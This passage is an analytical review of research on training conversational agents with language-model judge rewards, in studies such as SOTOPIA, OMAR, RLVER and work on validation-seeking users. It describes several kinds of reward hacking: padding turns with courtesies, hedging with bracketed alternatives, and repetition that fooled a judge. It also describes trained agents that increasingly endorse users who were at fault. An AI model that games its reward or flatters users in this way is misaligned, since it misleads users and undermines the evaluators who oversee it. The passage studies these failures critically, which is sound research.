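Compared with behavior cloning, the goal-only reward lengthened utterances by 39% and the full reward by 106%. Conversations also grew from an average of 14.4 turns to 19.6, so nearly all of them must have reached SOTOPIA's usual limit of 20. Overall, the agent trained on the full reward spoke about 2.8 times as many words per conversation. Human players, by comparison, had averaged 16.8 words per turn.

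Yu and colleagues worried that training might reduce the agent's speech to short, templated replies, so they used the numbers of words and turns as rough measures of engagement and diversity. They saw the longer utterances as a sign of "richer contributions." The counts rule out short replies, but a 77-word utterance can still follow a template, so counting how often the agent reuses the same openings and phrases would be a better test of diversity.

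One of the paper's examples shows why a reader might judge the length differently. The trained model plays Micah, a member of a support group whose goal is to help Giselle with her social anxiety without overwhelming her with information. His first reply is 90 words long. He says twice that he understands, suggests that she give a short presentation to a friend, assures her that it's fine to be nervous, and ends by saying how much he loves dressing up his dog. The commentary on the conversation praises his "clear and manageable strategies." Giselle might well find the reply kind, but it contains a lot of information given his goal of not overwhelming her.

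### Was it reward hacking?

Yu and colleagues argue that the gains don't just come from agents learning to please the judge, because they appear with five judges, with five conversation partners and in human ratings. All five judges scored the full method 0.56 to 0.90 points higher than the goal-only reward. But the judges may all give higher scores to long, considerate replies, and the gain in human ratings was only 0.09.

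GPT-4o scored all of these conversations, so changing the partner can't reveal a bias in the judge. The results also vary more by partner than the paper's summary suggests. Compared with behavior cloning, the full method gained 1.48 points on goals opposite GPT-4o but only 0.17 opposite Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude as the partner, the average over all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24. A difference of 0.17 means little, since the same method with GPT-4o as partner and judge scored 7.17 in one of the paper's tables and 7.39 in another.

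Human scores rose along with the judge's, but not always by as much. From the SOTOPIA-π method to the goal-only reward, utterances grew by 16 words, and GPT-4o's scores and human scores both rose by just under 0.4 points. From the goal-only reward to the full method, utterances grew by another 25 words, and GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.60 while human scores rose by 0.09. The gap between the judge's scores and human scores was 1.43 for the SOTOPIA-π method, 1.41 for the goal-only reward and 1.92 for the full method. This is what one would expect if the first increase in length added useful content and the second mostly raised the judge's scores.

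The human sample is too small to establish this. Four internal annotators rated 28 conversations per condition, two per conversation, without knowing which model was which. GPT-4o's scores match those in the paper's main results, which cover 140 conversations, so the human and GPT-4o columns probably describe different samples. If the standard error is about 0.7 points, as in *SOTOPIA-π*, the true difference in human scores between the goal-only and full methods could be from about −1.3 to +1.5.

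The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's rose from 0.674 for the SOTOPIA-π method to 0.754 for the goal-only reward and 0.866 for the full method. This is a real point in the method's favor, because it means that the judge still ranked the trained agent's conversations well. But it doesn't bear on the gap, because correlation ignores a constant. If J is the judge's score and H the human score, then

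corr(J + 2, H) = corr(J, H)

so a judge that gave every one of the agent's conversations two undeserved points would correlate with people exactly as well as before. If training makes all of an agent's conversations long, a bonus for length will look much like such a constant.

The believability scale is meant to catch needless repetition and excessive politeness, but its scores didn't change when utterances doubled in length. When Yu and colleagues added believability to the reward as a fourth component, the believability score fell to 8.78 and the goal score to 6.30. Because nearly everything gets a 9 for believability, the scores give the model little to learn from, and stretching their tiny differences to the full range from 0 to 1 may have added mostly noise. The paper reports human scores only for goal completion, so it doesn't show whether people found the longer turns natural.

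Secret-keeping got worse, from −0.09 to −0.61 on a scale from −10 to 0. A few serious leaks may account for this average, since it would be about −0.6 if one conversation in ten scored −6 and the rest scored 0. Agents rewarded only for goals, only for relationship or only for knowledge scored −0.06 or better, so none of the three components explains the decline alone. An agent that talks nearly three times as much has more chances to reveal a secret, but no experiment separates this from other effects of the combined reward.

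The best evidence of real skill comes from a change in how GPT-4o assigned credit. When it scored each line without the conversation's ending, the resulting agent got 6.69 for goals, slightly less than behavior cloning. If GPT-4o had simply been rewarding long, courteous lines, it could have done so just as well without the ending.

Over all 90 scenarios, an agent rewarded only for relationship scored higher on goals (8.33) than an agent rewarded only for goals (8.11). Yu and colleagues infer that the objectives are correlated. Warmth may help the agent achieve its goals, but it may also lead GPT-4o to give higher goal scores for the same outcome.

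The reward model also had a much weaker effect when it was used only to choose among replies. Yu and colleagues had the behavior-cloned model write several candidates and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The goal score rose from 6.76 to 6.85, compared with 7.81 after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore seems to have come from replies the cloned model would rarely have written. Those replies could have had better arguments, been much longer, or both.

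A length-matched comparison would help to separate the two. The simplest would limit the goal-only agent and the full agent to 50 words per turn and have both GPT-4o and people rate the conversations. If the full agent still scored higher, length could not be the main cause. Losing its lead would leave the question open, because the missing words might have contained useful offers. A second test could take existing transcripts and pad the goal-only agent's lines from 52 to 77 words with courtesies and restatements, adding no new offers or facts and leaving the partner's replies unchanged. Any rise in GPT-4o's score would measure its preference for length and courtesy alone, and human ratings of the same transcripts would show whether people share it. If the standard error is again about 0.7 points for 28 conversations, detecting a half-point difference in human scores would take roughly 240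 conversations per condition.

### One model in every role

In 2026, Jiang and colleagues went back to scoring whole conversations. Their method, OMAR ("One Model, All Roles"), trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in self-play on GPT-5's final scores. Each character gets at most five turns, so the agent can't raise its score by prolonging the conversation, though it can still lengthen its turns. Ordinary PPO would treat the conversation as one long text, which makes the credit for individual words extremely noisy. OMAR instead estimates how much each turn contributed, then divides that turn's credit among its words.

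Many scenarios set the characters' goals against each other, so in self-play one copy's gain is the other's loss, and comparing scores before and after training would have shown little. Jiang and colleagues therefore had their trained model, OMAR, hold 100 conversations with the untrained Qwen model. They did the same with Yu and colleagues' model, and GPT-5-Chat judged the results. OMAR came out ahead by moderate margins on the SOTOPIA scales. Its lead was larger on five measures that the reward did not include: persuasion, strategic commitment, empathy expression, mutual benefit seeking and, most notably, compromise seeking.

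Jiang and colleagues conclude that these skills emerged without direct supervision, and the reward did not explicitly include them. But GPT-5 supplied the reward, a closely related model did the evaluation, and no people rated the conversations. If both models favor the same considerate manner, the new measures may capture that preference under other names. Jiang and colleagues also attribute the compromises partly to the higher scores the judge gives for partial success, which would mean the reward taught compromise indirectly.

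The published examples include both real bargaining and stock phrases. In one, a seller wants $2.00 per pound for her apples and the buyer wants to pay $1.50. In 17 words, she offers $1.80 for a bulk order and adds delivery. In the example of empathy, Amara wants to make up with her friend Mia after hurting her in an argument. She thanks Mia for reminding her to be "more mindful about my emotional undercurrents." The line is readable but sounds rehearsed, and it concerns Amara's feelings more than Mia's. In the example of strategic commitment, Alex argues for fried chicken tonight by promising a salad bar tomorrow. The episode ends before then, so the judge can credit the promise but can't check whether Alex keeps it.

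Training also produced cruder faults: the small models sometimes repeated their instructions or other players' lines, or mixed several languages in one turn. GPT-5's scores are unlikely to have favored such turns, so the faults probably came from blurred credit rather than from how the judge scored. They don't contradict the earlier calculation that gibberish stays rare, because it assumed a starting model that almost never produces gibberish. Jiang and colleagues frequently observed these faults in models of this size.

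They took three countermeasures. First, they trained the model to imitate good conversations. During reinforcement learning, they then applied the GPT-5 turn filter described earlier. They also stopped a run early if reward hacking became severe, if a large share of turns failed the filter, or if the model's choice of words kept growing more random. They report that without these measures, training failed easily and produced little of value. They did not test the measures separately, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

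The filter catches only the faults GPT-5 detects, so a fluent but overlong reply would probably pass. The filter might even lead to longer turns, because a turn must show some reasoning to pass. "No, I'm cold too" is a natural thing for William to say, but it might fail this requirement.

OMAR's experiments with the game Werewolf are a separate case because they rewarded winning. Villagers try to identify hidden werewolves through discussion, then vote to eliminate someone. Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, giving winners 1 point, or 0.75 if they were eliminated early, and losers 0. GPT-5 still filtered individual turns but did not score the conversation. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

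Werewolves who survived to the end concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. This comparison is between players, not between the model before and after training, so it links concealment to survival but doesn't show that training increased concealment. The Werewolf runs could serve as a control for the SOTOPIA runs. If agents rewarded only for winning also became wordier and more courteous, the judge's scoring could not fully explain those changes.

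### Word counts in later systems

The results for OMAR, *SAVOIR* and Wang and colleagues' system, all from 2026, include no figures for utterance length, so they can't show whether the agents became wordier. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) does address one stylistic fault, using a reward that discourages repetition, which reduces looping utterances.

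*SAVOIR* should, in principle, give little credit to empty courtesies. It leaves out some of an agent's lines, simulates how the conversation would continue, and credits each line with its Shapley value, the average difference it makes to GPT-4o's score. In the paper's worked example, a character wants to finish a video game before she helps a friend with a speech. Her four lines together raise the expected score from 5.0 to 8.0. Half of that gain is credited to her concrete offer to finish in five minutes and write a detailed outline, while her cheerful closing line gets 0.3 points. A courtesy could still earn credit by making the simulated partner friendlier or GPT-4o's scoring more generous.

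Five experts gave *SAVOIR*'s replies 4.06 out of 5 for strategic quality and those of Yu and colleagues' method 3.41. Without word counts, we can't tell whether longer replies simply looked more strategic. GPT-4o's scores also leave some doubt about the size of the improvement. On hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, *SAVOIR* scored 7.18 for goals. That is 0.50 more than the 6.68 from its rerun of Yu and colleagues' method, but only 0.01 more than the 7.17 Yu and colleagues had reported.

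Wang and colleagues also retested Yu and colleagues' method, with four partners that included GPT-5.5. On scenarios held out from their training data, agents trained with the method reached their goals in 48.6% of cases, compared with 47.4% for behavior cloning. The relationship score fell from 0.292 to 0.260 on a scale from −1 to 1. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen partner, the success rate was 49.0%, slightly lower than the 49.9% for behavior cloning. The large gain measured with GPT-4o as the judge in the original study nearly disappeared under this different test.

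Wang and colleagues compared their judge's scores with people's on 100 conversations and found correlations of 0.930 for goals and 0.946 for relationship. They do not give the average scores, so the size of any gap between the judge's average and people's is unknown. Yu and colleagues have published their trained agent and reward model, so anyone could count the agent's stock phrases.

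## Does a higher judge score mean more human-like dialogue?

The SOTOPIA studies have no record of what a person would have said in the same scene, so they can't show directly whether training made an agent's speech more or less like human speech. With recorded human conversations, researchers can have a model write the next line and compare it with the line a person wrote. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model on this task, sometimes with a judge's scores and sometimes with the human lines. Training on the judge's scores made the replies less human by every other measure in the study. Researchers who asked the judge a different question and limited its influence have had better results.

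### Predicting a person's next line

The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of short written exchanges about everyday life that average seven or eight turns. Gandhi and colleagues split 11,118 of them at every turn to get 76,052 training examples, each consisting of a conversation so far and the line that came next. Their policy, the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote 16 candidate replies per example. A second copy of the same model judged each candidate against the real reply, giving up to 1 point for similarity of meaning and up to 1 for including all the information in the real reply. The researchers trained the policy on the sum of the two scores with GRPO.

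Gandhi and colleagues also considered scoring style and intention, but dropped both because even Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, gave scores that matched human ratings poorly. On 50 examples, the correlation was 0.35 for style and 0.34 for intention, compared with over 0.5 for the two criteria they kept. The reward therefore did not directly measure how a reply was worded.

Two models were trained with the judge, one that wrote out its reasoning before replying and one that didn't. Two more were trained without a judge. One of these used supervised training, which raised the probability of the real reply, and the other used a "latent reasoning" method, which did the same for a model that reasons first.

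One test measured the log-probability that each model gave to real replies it had not seen in training. In another, two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real replies, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate one or declared a tie. A model whose replies people couldn't tell from real ones would win about 50% of the time.

| Model | Final judge reward (maximum 2) | Mean log-probability of real replies | Perplexity | Wins against real replies |
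|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | −3.56 | 35 | 36.5% |
| Judge reward, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 81 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 27,000 | 0% |
| Supervised training | not used | −1.72 | 5.6 | 47.25% |
| Latent reasoning | not used | −1.24 | 3.5 | 49.75% |

Log-probabilities this close to zero must be averages per token. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. A perplexity of 35 means the model gives a typical token of the real reply a probability of about 1 in 35.

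The judge gave its highest scores to the model that was worst at predicting human dialogue. That model's perplexity was 27,000, not very far from the roughly 150,000 that random choice from Qwen's vocabulary would give. Wordiness alone can hardly explain this. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model concentrate probability on its own phrasing, leaving little for other phrasing, however ordinary. Perplexity therefore penalizes judge-trained models heavily and favors models trained on log-probability. The human comparisons don't have this problem, and their results were similar. The untrained model won more than a third of its comparisons, while the two judge-trained models won none.

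The order of the two best methods is uncertain, because only five of 200 judgments separate them.

### The habits that earned points

Gandhi and colleagues report that during judge training, replies became extremely long, reaffirmed earlier details, and included needless clarifying questions. Some contained several alternative replies in brackets, and others repeated the last few turns word for word. In the published examples, the model without reasoning produces an implausibly long monologue full of side concerns, while the model with reasoning keeps agreeing and is excessively polite.

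The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but then other forms of reward hacking appeared, which the paper doesn't describe. All the hacks were less effective when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge, so the problem was partly due to the small judge used in training. Claude Opus 4.5 was too expensive to use there.

The scoring rule was probably also at fault, because the policy has to reply without knowing which human reply it will be compared with. Suppose people asked "Are you free on Saturday?" are equally likely to say yes, to say they're working, or to ask why. A plain "yes" matches a third of the time, so it averages 0.33 for similarity and 0.33 for completeness, for a total of 0.67. A reply that includes all three answers always scores 1 for completeness, so it beats the plain answer even if it scores 0 for similarity. A perfectly accurate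 judge would therefore still reward a reply that no person would give.

This would explain the alternatives in brackets, and much of the length. Repeating recent turns may work similarly, since the real reply often mentions the same things. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in GPT-5, which they used without further training. When it imitated Reddit users, its comments scored high for similarity to the real ones, probably because they were long enough to cover more of the same points. Their wordiness also made them easier to recognize as a model's work.

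### Why matching human replies removes the pressure

Judge training averages a score over the model's own replies, which training can change. Supervised training averages over replies that people gave, and the model can't change those. It can only change how much probability it gives to each. If p is the distribution of human replies in some situation and q is the model's, then

E<sub>y∼p</sub>[log q(y)] = −H(p) − KL(p ‖ q)

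H(p) measures how varied the human replies are, and training can't affect it. The KL term measures how far the model's replies differ from people's, and it is zero only when q = p. The best model therefore produces each reply as often as people do. If people use "I completely understand" in 5% of replies, a model that uses it in 40% gets a worse score, however pleasant the phrase is.

In the Saturday example, a model that gives each of the three answers a third of the time has an average log-probability of −1.10, the best possible. A model that gives the combined answer 90% of the time and splits the other 10% evenly among the three real answers gets −3.40.

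Reasoning complicates the calculation. The probability of the real reply y in context x depends on the reasoning z that the model writes first, and there are far too many possible chains of reasoning to add up. Gandhi and colleagues instead maximize a quantity that can't exceed the true log-probability:

log p(y | x) ≥ E<sub>z</sub>[log p(y | x, z)]

The model samples 16 chains of reasoning for each example. Training favors chains that give the real human reply a higher probability than the group average, and it also raises the probability of that reply given each chain. The method needs no judge, and the human replies themselves limit the drift. Training worked best without a KL penalty and collapsed when the penalty was strong.

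In one test conversation, a mother is talking to her sick child. The supervised model has her suggest that the child go to the doctor, as if the child could go alone. The latent-reasoning model has her say, "I'll call the doctor. Don't worry. I'll stay home with you today." In another, someone's cat has run away. The supervised model asks where the cat went, which the speaker has already said. The latent-reasoning model replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. I've got a cat too. She's very cute." Gandhi and colleagues count this reply as empathy. A person might well say it, but a judge of emotional support might reasonably mark it down for tactlessness.

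The drawback of matching people is that the model learns to do what they do, whether or not it works. The formula doesn't include whether Mia gets the blanket, so if people in her position usually give up after two refusals, a perfectly trained Mia does too. The method also needs recordings of people in comparable situations, which mostly don't exist for SOTOPIA's invented scenarios.

Telling the model what the speaker wants is a partial answer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the human side of about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarized each user's aim in general terms, and the model was given this summary before it wrote the user's turns. On a separate set of conversations, its perplexity was 14.9 without the summary and 7.4 with it. A Llama assistant of the same size, told to play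 the user and given the same summary, had a perplexity of 36.3. The trained model's opening messages were about as varied as real ones. But it uses the summary only to predict what a person with that aim would say, and training doesn't reward it for achieving the aim.

Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants were worse at playing users. Judges are usually assistant models too, so it is less surprising that training on their scores moves agents away from human speech.

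### Limits of the experiment

The Gandhi experiment is close to a worst case. Its judge was a 3-billion-parameter copy of the policy, which is about as weak as judges get, and the model had no supervised phase before judge training. The KL penalty was also very weak, with a weight that the paper gives as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another. In the idealized calculation of exponential tilting, scoring 0.1 points higher than another reply multiplies a reply's relative probability by about 22,000 at the larger weight, and by far more at the smaller one.

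Two annotators and 100 replies per model are enough to establish a result as lopsided as zero wins, but not to rank methods that are close together. The annotators also judged single lines. In a live conversation, a partner would have answered the monologues, and the effects could have built up or corrected themselves over several turns. The judge scored how closely a line matched one real reply, while SOTOPIA scores goals and relationships, so the result doesn't show that SOTOPIA's reward would do the same damage.

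### Other attempts to train simulated people

A larger study of simulated users supports part of the result. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-5 mini as the judge, scoring how well each reply matched the real person's attitude, emotions and main points. According to a different judge, plain training of this kind improved the match by roughly 18%. In a separate test, 111 people wrote their own answers to Reddit posts and rated three simulated versions for similarity. Of these, 34 rated the untrained model's version most similar, and 31 chose the judge-trained model's. Unlike in the Gandhi experiment, judge training did not make the replies less human, but people saw no benefit from it.

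The third version, which came first for 46 people, was also trained with a judge. This time the judge separately scored the model's statements about the person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating, which gave the model more specific information than one score for the whole reply.

Wu and colleagues' judge ranked supervised training last, which differs from Gandhi and colleagues' finding. The trained model copied people's tone well, but its replies tended to be too long and often took the opposite side. The two results are compatible, because sounding like a person in small talk is easier than predicting a particular person's opinion about a family quarrel.

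The best evidence in favor of judge rewards comes from changing the question. Wang and colleagues showed a judge with 397 billion parameters a real user's earlier messages and two replies, one from the user and one from the model. The judge rated from 1 to 7 which was more likely to be the user's, with 7 meaning the model's. The reward was

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

where s is the rating. The cap at 5 means that the model earns nothing extra for seeming more human than the human, a form of reward hacking that had appeared in early runs. The researchers also began with supervised training and penalized replies much longer or shorter than the real one.

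In a further test, 360 people chose between real and simulated replies, making 600 choices per model for each kind of text. In chat, they picked the simulated reply 57% of the time after training with the judge reward, compared with 50% for a reward based on similarity and 49% for supervised training alone. On Reddit, the figures were 50%, 52% and 41%. Judge rewards can make replies more convincing to people, and here the similarity reward didn't make them less convincing either. The judge reward also penalized content the real reply didn't support, which removes much of the incentive to cover every possibility. Because the study changed several things at once, it's unclear how much each safeguard contributed.

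People preferred the simulated chat replies to the real ones 57% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would win 50% of the time. The margin of error is 5 points, so the preference is probably real. The model may have learned what people expect a human to sound like, which differs slightly from how humans sound. The study also tested a version of latent reasoning, which scored worse with the automated judge. That version rewarded only the reasoning and left out the direct training on real replies, and people never rated it, so its score provides little evidence about the full method.

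A judge that is asked whether a text is human can still be reward-hacked. In *Echo-N1*, a report from the company NatureSelect, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) prompted leading models to judge whether a companion chatbot's replies came from a person. Unlike Wang and colleagues' judge, these models had no real reply to compare with. The reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. One reply consisted of emotional declarations and ended by repeating "you" over and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it human with a confidence of 95, interpreting the repetition as overflowing emotion. The company replaced these judges with a model trained to tell human replies from machine ones. Its training data included whole conversations, because training on isolated lines had led to replies that sounded human but didn't fit what came before.

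Some rewards don't measure human-likeness at all. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to stop simulated patients with depression from cheering up after a few turns of counseling. A judge checked each line against the character's description, and training raised this consistency score by 37.6% for patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% for partners in casual conversation. The judge agreed with people on 75 to 90% of such checks. This shows that training on a judge's score can counteract an assistant's cheerful manner if the rubric rewards doing so. But a patient who recites the same symptoms in every turn would score perfectly, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize justified changes of mind or tone.

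Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, suspect that a single score gives a model too little to learn from, so their judge also writes a critique. The model tries again using the critique, and GRPO trains it on both attempts so that it won't need critiques later. Across ten tests of simulating people, the average score rose from 0.533 before training to 0.678 with scores alone and 0.726 with critiques. Training on scores alone improved results on both tests of imitating users, which rely partly on measures other than a judge, such as word variety. This is evidence that judge training doesn't always make language less human, although the results come from benchmarks, not human ratings. In SOTOPIA, however, training on scores alone made the agents worse at keeping secrets, as did Yu and colleagues' full method.

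The published critiques also describe flaws that a score can leave out. In one SOTOPIA scenario, the agent plays a seller who won't go below $17.30. At the first training step, the judge criticized the agent's repetition and "theatrical" phrasing. After 100 steps, the agent was proposing elaborate bonus schemes, and the judge again called its talk theatrical. The judge gave it 7 out of 10 for believability both times, so training on that score alone would have given the model no signal that a problem remained.

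## When does pleasing the evaluator turn into agreeing with everyone?

An agent trained to open every reply with "I completely understand" can still tell the other person that they were wrong. Training does more harm when it also stops the agent from saying so. The best evidence on when this happens comes from agents trained to comfort simulated users, with the users' reactions as the reward.

### A simulated user with a mood score

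In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to console people. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a user with a personality, a troubling story and a hidden goal for the conversation. After each reply from Qwen, it writes out what the user thinks and feels, then changes the user's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by at most 10 points. The user says goodbye if the score reaches 100 and breaks off the conversation if it drops to 0. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. The same model is both conversation partner and judge, unlike in SOTOPIA, where the judge reads the conversation without taking part.

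The 500 training characters have eight kinds of hidden goal, in roughly equal numbers. Sixty-six of them want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and 57 want sincere praise for how they acted. Others want advice, a patient listener or a critical look at what went wrong.

Wang and colleagues expect less reward hacking than usual, partly because the score comes with written reasons and follows consistently from the character's description, whereas a trained reward model is opaque. The users also vary, so the agent can't succeed by appealing to only one taste. Higher scores didn't simply come from longer replies. The best model, which wrote out its thoughts before answering, was at first more concise than the version that didn't, and its output grew longer only after its scores were already high.

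The word counts are good evidence against padding, but not against flattery, which can be very short. Consistency doesn't rule out flattery either. If a character's goal is to hear that he isn't to blame, the simulator should raise his score when he hears it, whether or not it's true. An agent that tells him so is doing what the score rewards, not exploiting a fault in it. Variety among users could help, provided some reward candor as strongly as others reward flattery.

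Training raised the best model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark scored by the same kind of simulated user, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. Its score in casual chat, which was not part of its training, rose from 37.8 to 62.1, and its mathematics score barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect how that model scores replies. Praise and deeper empathy became more common in the replies, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. Models that didn't write out their thoughts tended to settle on stock reassurances such as "You're not alone."

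Training with stricter simulated users, who responded well to 33% of supportive moves instead of 52%, produced a worse agent. It scored 66.4 on the ordinary benchmark. Even on a benchmark with strict users, it scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the agent trained with easier users. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict users give a weak model too little feedback to learn from. These results give developers a practical reason to train with users who are easy to please.

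S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Break RLVER?*, tested such models in 480 dialogues with difficult simulated users, who gaslit the agent, escalated, or pressed for unconditional validation. The RLVER model's final score, which reflects the simulated user's mood, was 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. But the two models did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well their replies tracked the user's emotional state (p = 0.650).

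### Raising the share of validation-seekers

Neither study measured whether the agent reassured people who were in the wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did so in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They rebuilt RLVER's training environment with a newer Qwen model as the simulator and varied the share of users who privately wanted validation, meaning either praise or to hear that they weren't at fault. That share was 0%, 12%, 24.6% (RLVER's own mix) or 50%. The agent never saw a user's goal. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model ten times with GRPO, once at 12% and three times at each of the other shares.

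The test used 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was to blame. The community had found half of these posters at fault. Each model wrote one reply to each post, and a reply counted as endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong, as in "You did nothing wrong", and named no fault of theirs. A reply could therefore be warm without endorsing the poster, as in "You must have been exhausted, and I can see why you snapped, but you owe her an apology."

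Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labeled the replies without being told which model had written them. On the 132 replies that two human annotators labeled the same way, the judges' labels matched theirs at least 96% of the time. Of 52 warm replies that also named a fault, the judges labeled only seven as endorsements.

By Qwen3.6's labels, the model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters before training and 34 to 36% after training without validation-seekers. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the rate by 3.1 points (95% interval 2.0 to 4.1), or by 4.4 points according to Gemma-4. At RLVER's own mix, this implies the agent wrongly reassures about 8 to 11 more of every 100 people at fault. The training conversations were in Chinese and the test posts in English, so the agent had learned something more general than a few stock phrases.

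Zhang and colleagues also added a request to the posts, asking the model to be honest and say directly if the poster was in the wrong. Averaged over the six runs at 24.6% and 50%, training raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 11.1 points with this request and 12.7 points without it. The request blocked an estimated 13% of the rise, with an interval from −18% to 34%, so it may help a little but can't help much. It also had little effect before training, lowering endorsement by 3.7 points according to one judge and 0.8 according to the other.

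The size of the effect varied widely between runs. With the honesty request, the first two runs at a 24.6% share rose by 13 and 6 points, and the first two at 50% rose by 11 and 21. With a third, more lenient judge, the slope was only 1.1 points per 10 points of share. The direction is well established, but a single run can't show how much a particular mix of users will change an agent.

### Lower bar or worse judgment?

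An agent might endorse more at-fault posters because it has become worse at telling them from other posters, or because it now endorses on weaker evidence of innocence. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed for yes-or-no decisions, separates these two explanations. In this theory, each post gives the agent an impression of the poster's innocence, measured in standard deviations, and the agent endorses the poster when that impression is above a threshold. Impressions of at-fault posters average 0, and impressions of the others average a higher value, d′, called *discrimination*. The *criterion*, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages.

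If H is the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses and F is the share of at-fault posters, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Before training, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34. This gives d′ = 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69 and c = 0.07.

Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% lowered c by an estimated 0.46. The second row of the table applies that change to the original rates and keeps d′ fixed. The third row shows a hypothetical loss of judgment, in which the rate rises by the same amount for at-fault posters but stays the same for the others.

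| | At-fault posters endorsed | Not-at-fault posters endorsed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34% | 61% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lower bar, same discrimination | 52% | 77% | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| Worse discrimination | 52% | 61% | 0.23 | −0.16 |

The trained agents resembled the second row. They endorsed both groups more often, and d′ rose by an estimated 0.12 according to Qwen3.6 and 0.06 according to Gemma-4, though the smaller figure is compatible with no change. The calculation assumes that impressions vary equally in both groups, which can't be confirmed from one pair of rates per run.

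The judgment that remained was weak to begin with. With a d′ of 0.69, a model shown one at-fault and one not-at-fault poster would rate the not-at-fault poster more favorably about 69% of the time.

A lower bar for endorsement is also easy to miss in an overall accuracy score. In the table's example, the number of at-fault posters who get an endorsement rises from 170 to 260 in 1,000 posts, while the number of blameless posters who don't get one falls from 195 to 115. The total number of mistakes barely changes, from 365 to 375, but more of them are endorsements of people who were at fault.

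### Where the flattery came from

The formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that weak optimization makes agreement more common when agreement receives a higher average reward than correction. If the agent can't see what each user wants, that average covers all users.

Suppose, as an invented example, that endorsing an at-fault user adds 0.3 to the reward if the user is a validation-seeker and nothing otherwise. If validation-seekers are a share s of users, endorsement adds 0.3s on average, and training with a KL penalty of β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(0.3s/0.2). A model that starts out endorsing at-fault users 34% of the time stays at that rate when s is zero, and rises to 38% when s is 12%, 43% when s is 24.6% and 52% when s is 50%. The values 0.3 and 0.2 were chosen to give rises of about the observed size, so the match is not evidence. But the example shows how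 a minority of validation-seekers can make a model more likely to endorse any at-fault user.

If the other users preferred correction by 0.05, endorsement would earn more reward on average only once validation-seekers made up more than a seventh of the users. So a varied population can protect against flattery, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding users who reward a challenge. RLVER's mix of users rewarded challenges too little to provide this protection. The agent rarely challenged users during training, so those who might have liked it had little to reward. Even among users who wanted reflection or analysis, the endorsement rate rose from 71% to 92%. The agent had little chance of identifying these users, because the opening message was a poor guide to the user's goal.

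The outside judge was not the source of the increased endorsement. In further runs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a 1-to-10 rating of the whole dialogue. Qwen3.6 gave this rating without seeing the user's profile or emotion score, and its rubric did not mention agreement. With no validation-seekers, endorsement stayed within 3 points of the starting model in all three runs. When half the users were validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty was 13.1 points higher than with none. Under the emotion score, the same difference was 17.4 points.

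A judge's score doesn't necessarily produce flattery by itself, but it can pass on the simulated users' preferences. The judge read the users' replies, as SOTOPIA's judge reads the partner's, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with emotion scores it wasn't shown.

For Qwen, Zhang and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that any long training run would have had this effect. Runs with more validation-seekers moved further from the starting model, but in runs without them, endorsement never shifted by more than 3 points, however far the model had moved. With Llama-3.1-8B, endorsement rose by 6 points in one run without validation-seekers, so the user mix doesn't explain all of that model's change.

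Other evaluators are themselves biased toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score replies to factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Whether an outside judge adds flattery therefore has to be measured for each judge and each kind of conversation.

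As a remedy, the same theory suggests subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the agent agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing, but did not train a model with it. Using the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know when the user is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried penalties of their own design, which worked in some runs and failed or backfired in others.

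### When the agent knows what the user wants

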